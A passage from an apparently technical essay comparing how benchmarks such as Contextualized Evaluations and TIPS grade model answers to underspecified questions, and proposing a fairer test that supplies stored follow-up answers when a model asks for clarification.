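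The judge-only condition of Contextualized Evaluations avoids this problem because the model has to respond without the context. But it compares finished answers, which disadvantages a model that responds with a question.

*TIPS* (2026) used nearly the opposite rule for questions known to be underspecified. Its LLM judge marks a clarification request or an abstention as acceptable and a direct answer as unacceptable. This gives a model a reason to ask for clarification on the states question. But the rule would also penalise a model for making the obvious assumption that "the next Winter Olympics" means the next Games from today. A conditional answer doesn't clearly fit either label, because it both answers the question and addresses the missing information.

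The follow-up answers that Malaviya and colleagues stored could support a fairer test. If a model asked "Which country?", a program could reply "Nigeria" and let the model continue. The judge would then grade the final answer against the same context whether the model had asked, given a conditional answer or guessed. The judge could also deduct a little for each unnecessary question.
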